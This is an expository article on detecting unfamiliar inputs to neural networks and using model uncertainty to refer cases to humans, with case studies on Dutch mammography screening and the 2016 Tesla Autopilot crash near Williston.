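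Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the closest stored photographs instead of to the cluster centres. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that such distances avoid the growing confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for scores, but need more computation or memory. Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a detection score.

No detector is best for every network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that differed only in how they were trained. The more accurate versions were not generally better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and how well many detectors worked depended on the training method. A published ranking of detectors may therefore not apply to an engineer's own network.

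### Training with examples of "anything else"

Engineers can also change the network so that unfamiliar inputs produce low scores. Outlier exposure adds a second set of images to the training data, which belong to none of the classes, and rewards the network for spreading its scores evenly over them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\, \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{out}}}\, \ell\big(f(x'), u\big)$$

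The loss $\ell$ is the usual training error, $D_{\text{in}}$ is the set of familiar images, and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of added ones. The target $u$ gives every class the same score, which is one third on the three-breed site. The number $\alpha$, unrelated to the scaling factor above, sets how much the added images count.

Hein and colleagues used noise as the added images and searched near each noise picture for the variant that gave the highest confidence. This training cut the share of house numbers that passed the CIFAR-10 network's threshold from 78% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy. The share of CIFAR-100 pictures that passed stayed at about 71%. Training on noise helped with pictures that look very different from the training data, but not with photographs of similar objects.

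Training a network to have low confidence on a wide range of real photographs, used as outliers, can make it worse at recognising unusual pictures of the classes it has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without this outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of familiar classes that had been altered, for example by blurring, or came from a different source.

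A more direct approach gives the classifier an additional class called "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the additional class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but was unreliable with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. An additional class works if the engineer can predict what people will upload. This is partly realistic for the dog site, since cats and rabbits are obvious candidates. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic for autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar objects are different each time.

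Rashid and colleagues added a class designed to get the highest score far from the training data. Its logit uses the squares of the features with positive weights, so when the features are large enough, it grows faster than the ordinary logits, which are linear in the features. In a ReLU network, the additional class then gets almost all the probability for nearly every input that is far enough away. In their illustration, a network trained with ordinary outlier exposure had low confidence at a moderate distance from its training data but became confident again further out. Like the theorem it addresses, the guarantee applies only far from the training data, and a cat photograph is not far away in this sense. They therefore also train the additional class on a collection of outlier images.

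Dermatology provided an early medical test of this idea. Many skin conditions are too rare for a classifier to learn individually, but together they are common enough that a clinic will regularly see one. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Roy, Ren and colleagues treated these conditions as unfamiliar inputs. None of the rare conditions in the test had appeared in training, so the network could not succeed just by recognizing them. The researchers gave the network a separate class for each rare condition in its training data, rather than one class for all of them, and added up those classes' scores to decide whether a picture was unfamiliar. This performed better than the leading methods that also trained on outliers, and pretraining and ensembles improved it further.

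The dermatology test was harder than separating digits from photographs of clothes, because the familiar and unfamiliar pictures all showed diseased skin. However, the rare conditions used in training were a reasonable guide to those in the test. The keyboard-and-porcupine network had no comparable training examples to prepare it for a hamster.

### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A low softmax score means that the network does not clearly favor one of its classes, and a large feature distance means that the input's features are unusual. Neither establishes that the input came from a different source. A classifier learns only what separates its classes, so it may never compute the property that would distinguish an unfamiliar input.

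In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached an accuracy of 95%. When it was given pictures of dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks requires little more than detecting an animal, so the network had little need to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs. In another experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks.

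Familiar inputs can also get scores that make them look unfamiliar. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so more than one label may be correct. Networks are much less certain about these photographs than about others, even though they come from the same collection as the training data. When Li and colleagues tested whether score-based detectors could tell them apart from unfamiliar images, the detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. A dog site would have the same difficulty with a photo of a beagle next to a poodle.

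Li and colleagues measured how common such errors are by testing 14 models for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on three collections of unfamiliar images. At the 95% threshold, the models accepted an average of 66.5% of these images as familiar when using the highest softmax score. They also accepted more than 60% when using energy, entropy or the highest logit. Larger models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside the 1,000, the small ResNet-18 accepted 83% of images using the softmax score, while the largest model, which was first trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%.

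A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because it doesn't use the information they contain. Li and colleagues separated these causes by training a simple classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector isn't trained on the unfamiliar images, so this classifier indicates roughly the best any detector could do with those features. With the largest model's features, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points short of perfect. The researchers attributed much of the remaining error to irrelevant features. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on the others.

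This part of the evidence weakens the claim that detecting unfamiliar inputs is hopeless. If the features of large models contain most of the necessary information, an engineer who knows roughly what unfamiliar inputs to expect can use it to detect them. The evidence is much stronger against a detector meant to work for any unfamiliar input without examples.

Li and colleagues argue separately against using model uncertainty. They say it would disappear with unlimited dog photographs, so a detector that relied on it could not flag a cat as unfamiliar. In their experiment, a network classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, and they calculated the uncertainty in the weights of its last layer. As they added training images of these classes, this uncertainty shrank and detection worsened until it was little better than a single network's.

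The experiment is convincing for methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain. The general argument rests on a less certain assumption, that unlimited familiar data would leave only one plausible function. Two networks can agree on every possible photo of a dog and still give different answers for a cat, and then no number of dog photos would remove their disagreement. The experiment does not test whether real ensembles keep this disagreement, which depends on how they are trained.

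Instead of a classifier, one could train a model of the familiar images themselves and refuse any image to which it assigns a low probability. Li and colleagues show why this also fails. Suppose half of the familiar pictures show cats of 10 breeds and the other half show dogs of 1,000 breeds, with all breeds equally common within their half. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captured the frequencies perfectly would assign every dog a lower probability than any cat, even though both are familiar. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image comes from elsewhere depends on how common it is there relative to how common it is in the training data, and a model of the training data estimates only the latter.

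Detection works better when the unfamiliar images look less like the known classes. Without any special training, Hein and colleagues' digit network failed to flag 0.3% of grey photographs and 12% of pictures of clothes, but 37% of handwritten letters. *BootOOD* (2025) reports the same pattern across larger benchmarks, where detectors added to an already trained classifier often stop improving once the unfamiliar images resemble the known classes, as a cat resembles a dog.

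Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still hard with newer models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on classifiers of various sizes, using unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. The best combination of detector and classifier used a seven-billion-parameter model and still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold, while the best detector for ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUROC within 0.01 of random guessing.

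Flaws in the benchmarks cause some poor results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a widely used test that counted one of the classifier's own training classes as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 once the test was set up correctly. The paper presents this finding as complementary to the criticism by Li and colleagues, which concerns clean benchmarks. It also found a similar gap between real detectors and a classifier with access to unfamiliar examples. Still, a correction this large is a reason to be cautious about any single benchmark figure, good or bad.

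Another response to the criticism is that the right score depends on what the operator needs. A blurred photo of a beagle comes from a different distribution than sharp photos, but if the site identifies the breed correctly, it has no reason to refuse the photo. Li and colleagues agree that handling such photos well is often better than flagging them. A score that reflects how hard the classes are to tell apart is useful to an operator who cares only about wrong answers, even though it does not show which distribution a photo comes from. The criticism still holds for the cat that the network classifies as a beagle with high confidence, because such a score offers little protection against that error.

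### Models that have learned about cats

Vision-language models change the dog site's problem because they learn from huge collections of captioned images rather than from a fixed list of breeds. In one common design, the model turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a beagle" and chooses the closest phrase. The operator can add "a photo of a cat" to the phrases without collecting any cat pictures.

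A list of additional words then serves as the "anything else" class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, such a list improved on the best score-based detector for six of eight vision-language models, by between 1.4 and 8.7 percentage points. The crucial factor was which words the list contained and how many. The weakness of the additional class therefore remains, because someone must still think of the right words, but it is milder because adding a word such as "hamster" takes much less effort than collecting photographs of hamsters.

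Pretraining on large datasets also makes it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar. A cat is not on the dog site's list of breeds, but cats are certainly in the training data of a model that learned from the internet. Li and colleagues saw a related effect when they tested models first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come. These models were much better at detecting the pictures, but their accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. A pretrained model's high detection score may partly reflect earlier training on similar pictures.

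Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, therefore define unfamiliarity separately for each model. They collected more than 30,000 images for 560 concepts, including recent inventions, fictional things and objects from particular cultures, and tested 37 vision-language models. For each model, they took 2,000 ordinary reference pictures and recorded each picture's highest similarity to any of the concept phrases. They set the model's threshold so that about 95% of these similarities fall below it. They count a test image as recognised if its similarity to the phrase for its own concept is above the threshold.

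The recognition rate ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. On a harder subset, no model reached 60%. The average on that subset rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 52.4% for those released in 2025, though it fell from 2022 to 2023. On the full set, the 2025 models did slightly worse than those from 2024.

These rates probably understate how well the models could do on the dog site. Luo and colleagues chose the harder images because an older model had scored them as poor matches for their phrases. Their threshold is also strict, because an image can fall below it even when its own phrase is the closest match, in which case the model would have named it correctly.

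Even a common object can be unfamiliar if it appears in an unusual form or place. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked ten vision-language models whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a vehicle at the edge of a street scene. They classed a case as difficult if two other models had both matched the object poorly to the picture. GPT-4o answered 91.95% of the questions correctly on ordinary cases and 65.13% on difficult ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points for most of the ten models.

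Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the difficult cases from 64% to 73% but made GPT-4o worse overall. All ten models belong to earlier generations, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Lin and colleagues also measured accuracy, not detection. A model that is right 65% of the time could still be useful if its confidence fell on the cases it gets wrong, because the operator could then send those pictures to a person.

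## Screening mammograms: sending uncertain cases to radiologists

Breast-screening programmes regularly examine healthy women with mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. They already employ radiologists who can read the cases software is uncertain about. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that in the Netherlands two radiologists must read each examination. They recall a woman for further tests if they see something suspicious. In a large set of Dutch examinations, about 24 in 1,000 led to a recall and about 7 in 1,000 to the detection of a cancer, so most of the women examined are healthy. Software could read some of the examinations if the programme had a rule for choosing which ones to leave to the radiologists.

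### When a referral is worth its cost

Referral means passing an input to a human because the model is too uncertain. It takes up the radiologists' time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough expected harm. If $p$ is the probability that the software's answer is wrong, the programme should refer when

$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{referral}}$$

Suppose an error costs 100 and a referral costs 2, in money or any other common unit. The programme should then refer every examination with more than a 2% chance of error. At a 5% chance, leaving the decision to the software costs 5 on average, more than the 2 for a referral. At a 1% chance, it costs 1 on average, less than a referral.

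Missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman unnecessarily. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed cancer, 5 to an unnecessary recall, and 2 to referring a mammogram to a radiologist, and let $q$ be the probability that the woman has cancer. Declaring her healthy without a radiologist has an expected loss of $100q$, which is below 2 only if $q$ is below 2%. Recalling her without a radiologist has an expected loss of $5(1-q)$, which is below 2 only if $q$ is above 60%. Radiologists should read every mammogram in between. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) applies expected utility, the general form of this calculation, to software that rules out mammograms so that radiologists don't have to read them.

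The simple rule also assumes that the radiologist is always right. If the radiologist would be wrong on the same examination with probability $r$, a referral lowers the chance of error only from $p$ to $r$, and the rule becomes

$$(p - r) \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{referral}}$$

If $r$ is 1%, the threshold for $p$ rises from 2% to 3%. If the software and the radiologist would each be wrong 10% of the time, referring the case does not make an error less likely, however uncertain the software is.

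### Coverage and risk

A model that answers some inputs and passes on the rest performs selective prediction. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting the risk at every possible coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose software reads 100 examinations, gets eight wrong, and ranks all 100 by uncertainty. Its curve might pass through these points:

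| Coverage | Examinations left to the software | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 90% | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 70% | 70 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 0% |

If the uncertainty scores were random, the risk would average 8% at every coverage. If they ranked the examinations perfectly, the eight errors would be the eight most uncertain examinations, so the risk would be zero at 92% coverage.

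If the radiologists have time for exactly 30 of the 100 examinations, the programme sends them the 30 with the highest uncertainty, and one error remains. This selection depends only on how the examinations rank, so software that reported half the true chance of error for every examination would select the same 30.

Under the 2% cost rule, however, that software would wrongly keep every examination with a true chance of error between 2% and 4%, so a cost threshold also requires calibrated probabilities.

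Engineers can partly avoid this requirement by setting the threshold on past examinations with known outcomes. Because they can count the errors each threshold would have allowed, the one they choose compensates for a wrong scale in the uncertainty estimates. It no longer does this reliably if later examinations differ from the past ones.

The overall error rate is a poor measure of screening performance, because software that declared every woman healthy would be wrong in less than 1% of examinations. Screening studies therefore report the number of cancers and recalls per 1,000 examinations. They also report sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly judges healthy.

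In an influential medical test of referral, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained deep networks to detect retinal damage from diabetes in photographs and measured the networks' uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout (*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*). Depending on the network and the data, they had to refer between 0% and 20% of cases to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which they cite as a recommendation of Britain's National Health Service. The uncertainty picked out unfamiliar pictures better on some tasks than on others. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) later built a benchmark for such referrals that includes pictures from another country and disease more severe than any in the training data (*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*).

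### A test on Dutch screening examinations

The results of a screening programme depend on both the network's accuracy on the cases it keeps and the radiologists' accuracy on the rest. Sarah Verboom and her colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center calculated both in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, published in *Radiology* in August 2025. The data covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. The women had 332 cancers that screening detected and 34 interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Two radiologists had read each examination at the time.

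The software works in three stages, according to the trade-press summary *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*. A detector marks suspicious regions, a neural network classifies each region, and a final step combines the results into a malignancy score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. The uncertainty estimate covers only the classification stage, which the team considered the main source of error because the detector marks regions so readily that it rarely misses a cancer.

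The reading strategy uses one threshold for uncertainty and another for the malignancy score. If an examination's uncertainty is above the threshold, two radiologists read it regardless of its malignancy score. For the rest, the malignancy score alone determines whether the woman is recalled. Verboom's team divided the women into two equal groups. On the first group, they searched for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did. They tested these thresholds on the second group and compared the strategy with three others.

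| Strategy | Examinations read by radiologists | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Referral by uncertainty | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.6 |
| Referral by high malignancy score | 91.1% | similar to two radiologists | similar to two radiologists |
| Software alone | 0% | similar to two radiologists | 52.8 |

The software thus decided 38% of the examinations without a radiologist. RSNA gives the uncertainty strategy's recall rate as 23.6 per 1,000 examinations in one place and 23.7 in another. AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload Maintain Performance* also gives both figures, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.6 to 25.5. The difference is about two women in some 20,700 test examinations, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

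The difference in detected cancers was not statistically significant. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports a P value of 0.14 and a confidence interval of 5.5 to 7.7 cancers per 1,000 for the uncertainty strategy. Because cancers are rare, a small drop in detection could go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

Across all examinations, the software performed worse than a radiologist. At the specificity of double reading, it caught 61.6% of the cancers, while the two radiologists caught 72.3%. A single radiologist caught 69.2%. The uncertainty estimate helped because it identified examinations on which the software did much better. The software's AUROC was 0.96 on the certain cases and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. On the certain cases, its sensitivity was 85.4%, close to the radiologists' 88.9%.

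Cancer was about as common among the certain cases (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000). The estimate therefore sorted the examinations by how reliably the software could read them, not by how likely the women were to have cancer.

In two of the referred cases, women aged 67 and 63 had invasive cancer, but their malignancy scores of 40 and 44 were too low for the software to recall them. Their uncertainty values of 0.86 and 0.98 were high enough to send both examinations to the radiologists, who had recalled the women.

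### Why a simple measure was enough

Verboom's team compared eight uncertainty measures, calculated either for the most suspicious region or for all regions. Some used the spread across repeated Monte Carlo dropout passes, and others used only the network's probability. Three of the eight reduced the radiologists' workload while preserving the screening results. The best was the entropy of the averaged malignancy score for the most suspicious region.

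When the choice is between benign and malignant, this entropy depends only on how close the averaged score is to 50%. With a threshold of 0.6 bits, the software would classify regions that score below about 15% or above about 85% and send the rest to radiologists. Like any predictive entropy, the measure doesn't show whether the dropout passes disagreed.

The group had already found little difference between the two approaches in a pilot study, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024). They ran a network repeatedly while skipping random layers, and measured uncertainty as either the variance of the outputs or the entropy of their average. They used 6,477 suspicious regions from 734 examinations, half of them with cancer. At the radiologists' specificity, the network's sensitivity was 92.1% on all regions. On the more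 certain half, it was 96.9% when they selected by variance and 97.1% by entropy, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely. Both the pilot and the later study used Dutch screening data with nearly the same number of cancers, so the pilot does not independently confirm the later result.

The result fits the purpose of referral, which is to catch likely errors, whatever their cause. A blurred region and an unusual tumour can both lead to a wrong decision. Measuring only the disagreement between passes would miss regions where every pass gives a similarly uncertain prediction.

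However, entropy is the same for scores of 2% and 98%, even though wrongly dismissing a woman with cancer is much worse than wrongly recalling a healthy one. A programme can account for this difference by setting separate limits for low and high scores. It needs only the score to do this, provided the score is calibrated or the programme sets the limits using past outcomes.

It is therefore surprising that referral by malignancy score alone saved so little work in the Dutch comparison. Part of the reason may be that this strategy let the software dismiss women but not recall them, so it could miss cancers that the radiologists had found but could not detect any that they had missed. The uncertainty strategy also let the software recall women on its own, and the cancers it detected that way could make up for those it missed. The gap between 91.1% and 61.9% is therefore not due to the uncertainty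 estimate alone.

Other software has saved more reading with the score alone. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated 11 combinations of software and radiologists on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, using a score from 1 to 10. Dismissing examinations that scored 1 to 5 halved the amount of reading. Detected cancers fell from 0.61% to 0.60% of examinations, and recalls fell from 3.2% to 2.6%. Dismissing scores up to 9 lowered detection to 0.53%. These savings aren't directly comparable with the Dutch ones, because the Norwegian simulation allowed a small drop in detected cancers and the Dutch thresholds had to avoid any. But the results suggest that the benefit of adding an uncertainty measure depends on the software and on how large a drop in detection a programme would tolerate.

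### Errors and burdens that the averages hide

The uncertainty strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had detected. The first radiologist saw nothing abnormal in a 52-year-old woman's mammogram, the second considered it suspicious, and arbitration led to a recall. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, visible as small calcifications. The software gave her examination a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so under the strategy no radiologist would have seen her images.

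That single case counts only cancers that the radiologists had caught. With a sensitivity of 85.4% on the certain cases, the software would miss about one in seven of the cancers there, and the radiologists missed many of the same ones. Baltzer's editorial on the study, *When AI Knows Its Limits* (2025), was more generous. *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, by Allegretto, quotes him as calling the software's output on these cases "consistently accurate". It would be better to describe the output as about as accurate as double reading.

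The savings were also uneven, because younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain results. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram. These women would still get the double reading they get now, so the strategy would not directly harm them, but it would save radiologists little work on their mammograms.

Under the uncertainty strategy, the software alone would have made 19% of recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations. Verboom said most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and she suggested that radiologists could check these recalls. This would hardly reduce the work saved, because almost all of it comes from dismissals. The share of examinations that radiologists read would rise only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* quotes a similar proposal from the study, in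 which the software decides only examinations with a low malignancy score and high certainty. The effect of such a check on cancer detection would need testing, since radiologists might overrule some correct recalls.

The study was retrospective, and the radiologists had read the examinations without software sorting them first. They might read differently if they knew that every examination in front of them was difficult. The researchers did not measure reading time. If uncertain examinations take longer to read, removing 38% of the examinations saves less than 38% of the time. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, so a different scanner could change both the scores and the uncertainty values that the thresholds depend on.

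Verboom also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably not transfer directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. One possible reason is that a single reading lowers the threshold in the referral rule. If a single reading costs 1 instead of 2 and an error still costs 100, the threshold falls from 2% to 1%, and the programme should refer more examinations.

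### When radiologists find the same cases difficult

Verboom told Allegretto that the radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations with high uncertainty. This weakens the case for some referrals, because a referral helps only to the extent that the radiologist is more reliable than the software on that examination, and the uncertainty estimate describes only the software.

Learned deferral addresses this by also using records of what the experts decided. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) proposed CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. The system learns from past cases with the diagnostic software's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates the scores at which clinicians are right more often than the software, and defers to the clinicians at those scores.

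Suppose that at scores around 0.4 the software was right in 80% of past cases and the clinicians in 95%, while at scores around 0.6 both were right in 85%. A rule based on the software's uncertainty would treat both ranges alike, since they are equally far from 0.5. A learned rule would defer to the clinicians only at scores around 0.4. It also doesn't need calibrated scores, because it learns from past outcomes how often the software is right at each score.

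On British breast-screening data, Dvijotham and colleagues reported that their method produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, missed cancers at the same rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. This evidence was also retrospective. The method also needs records of clinicians' decisions, and what it learns from these may no longer hold if the staff or their habits change.

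In all these strategies, the uncertainty determines who reads the examination. Hospitals could instead show the estimate to the radiologist, as Gal originally proposed, but its value would then depend on how people use it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people recruited online to predict incomes with a model's help. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggested that for accuracy to improve, people also need knowledge that the model lacks. Radiologists have more of that knowledge than the participants did, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about them.

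Evidence from mammography is more about the software's suggestions than its stated uncertainty. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers examined cancers that the software had failed to mark. They fixated on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without the software, and each fixation was slightly shorter. The researchers considered this consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice and check less carefully. The differences are small, but a low uncertainty value next to a wrong "normal" could plausibly strengthen this tendency. Sending uncertain examinations for an ordinary double reading avoids this risk if the radiologists don't see the software's result.

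### Statistical limits and clinical trials

Before removing examinations from the radiologists' pile, a programme would want to know how many cancers could be among them. Observing none is weak evidence if the sample is small. With $n$ independent dismissed cases and no cancers among them, the one-sided 99% upper limit for the true cancer rate is

$$1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

With 1,000 dismissed cases and no cancers among them, the limit is 4.6 cancers per 1,000, about half the rate among all the Dutch examinations. Lowering it to 0.46 per 1,000 requires 10,000 such cases.

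Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, built a dismissal method around this kind of limit. They calculated the limit for whole examinations because pictures of the same woman are not independent, and counting them separately would make the limit look too low. Each examination gets the highest score of any of its pictures, so one suspicious picture is enough to keep the examination for a radiologist. During training, the method repeatedly recalculates the dismissal threshold and penalises the network when the scores of pictures with cancer come close to it.

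Shafie and colleagues tested the method on 5,997 screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them with cancer. With the threshold set to send at least 98% of the cancers to radiologists, the method dismissed 19.7% of the cases. The same network with ordinary training could not meet that target. On 11,913 examinations from the United States and Australia, the method doubled the share of cases dismissed, from 7.0% to 14.3%. When they trained it on those examinations and tested it on the Canadian ones, it dismissed 13.0%, about a third less than after training on Canadian data. A hospital that buys software trained elsewhere might therefore be able to dismiss fewer cases than in the published results. The 98% target is also based on few cases, because with 149 cancers it allows only two misses.

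Prospective studies have so far tested sorting mammograms by suspicion of cancer more than by uncertainty. Shafie and colleagues cite MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial in which software support reduced radiologists' reading by 44% while maintaining cancer detection. Later analyses found that the rate of interval cancers was no worse than with standard double reading. Mann, a Radboud researcher quoted by DutchNews.nl, said that Sweden calls in a second radiologist only when the software's result is doubtful. At least one radiologist still sees every mammogram, unlike in Verboom's strategy.

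Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Spain went further and removed low-risk examinations from human reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations in this prospective study. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by almost as much, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. A programme with too few radiologists would have to weigh the reading time saved against the additional follow-up tests.

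Verboom's team is planning a prospective study of its own strategy. *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* describes another trial, which will compare ways of using commercial software in tomosynthesis, a technique that combines X-ray pictures from several angles. The organisers plan to shortlist products by AUROC, then have ten radiologists compare them on 200 examinations for detection performance, reading time and ease of use. None of these criteria measures how well a product's uncertainty predicts its errors, so the selection could favour software with a slightly higher AUROC over software that would make safer referrals.

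## Road scenes: finding out why a model fails

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and adjusts its speed to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky (The Next Web, 2016).

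Gal used this explanation in his thesis chapter to argue for uncertainty estimates. Kendall and Gal (2017) repeated it on the first page of *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, writing that if the system had assigned high uncertainty to its error, it might have been able to make better decisions and "likely avoid disaster".

### What the investigators found

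The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explained the crash differently in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). It found that Tesla's system did not identify a truck crossing the car's path and was not designed to. Its findings do not mention the trailer's colour. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. Investigators recovered pictures from the car's camera, but none showed the crash, so nobody can run the scene through a network to test Tesla's explanation.

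*Investigation PE 16-007* (2017), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covered 43,781 Tesla cars and examined their braking and Autopilot systems. NHTSA found no defect, the NTSB reports. Automatic emergency brakes at the time were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the companies NHTSA asked had designed theirs to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. According to Green Car Reports, the Tesla's image-processing chip identified vehicles using a database of pictures of their rear ends.

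A similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, also makes the bright sky look less important. A partly automated Tesla and a semitrailer collided at an intersection there at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, before sunrise (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020).

In the Williston crash, the NTSB named both the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as parts of the probable cause. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the car driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. He did not brake or steer before the impact. The NTSB attributed his inattention to overreliance on the automation, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stay disengaged for so long.

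### Whether an uncertainty estimate would have helped

A detector that looks for the rear ends of vehicles returns a list of the vehicles it has found. If the side of a trailer matches nothing, the detector adds no entry to the list, so it has no answer for the trailer that could come with an uncertainty. Gal was thinking of a different kind of component, a network that labels every pixel as sky, vehicle, road and so on. Such a network produces scores for the trailer's pixels, but it could have been confidently wrong about them, as the dog-breed classifier can be about a cat.

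The warning would also have had to come early enough for the driver to stop. At 74 mph, the car covered 33 metres per second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 128 metres to stop, so the warning must come at least 3.9 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, though the trailer was in the car's lane for only part of that time.

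Kendall and Gal's method was too slow for real-time use. Their network needed 150 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor, and estimating model uncertainty with 50 dropout passes often made it 50 times slower. That is 7.5 seconds per image, during which the Tesla would have travelled about 250 metres. Kendall and Gal left real-time estimates of model uncertainty to future work. Faster processors and single-pass methods have since reduced the delay.

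False alarms are a more persistent problem. A system that checks ten images per second checks 22,200 in 37 minutes. If it had raised an alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones, the driver would have heard roughly 22 false alarms on that trip and might well have stopped taking them seriously.

It is also unclear how the driver would have responded to an alarm. Seven times during the trip, the car displayed a message telling him to hold the steering wheel, and six times it followed the message with a chime. It never had to sound the second, louder chime, so he evidently responded to sounds, but the NTSB points out that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

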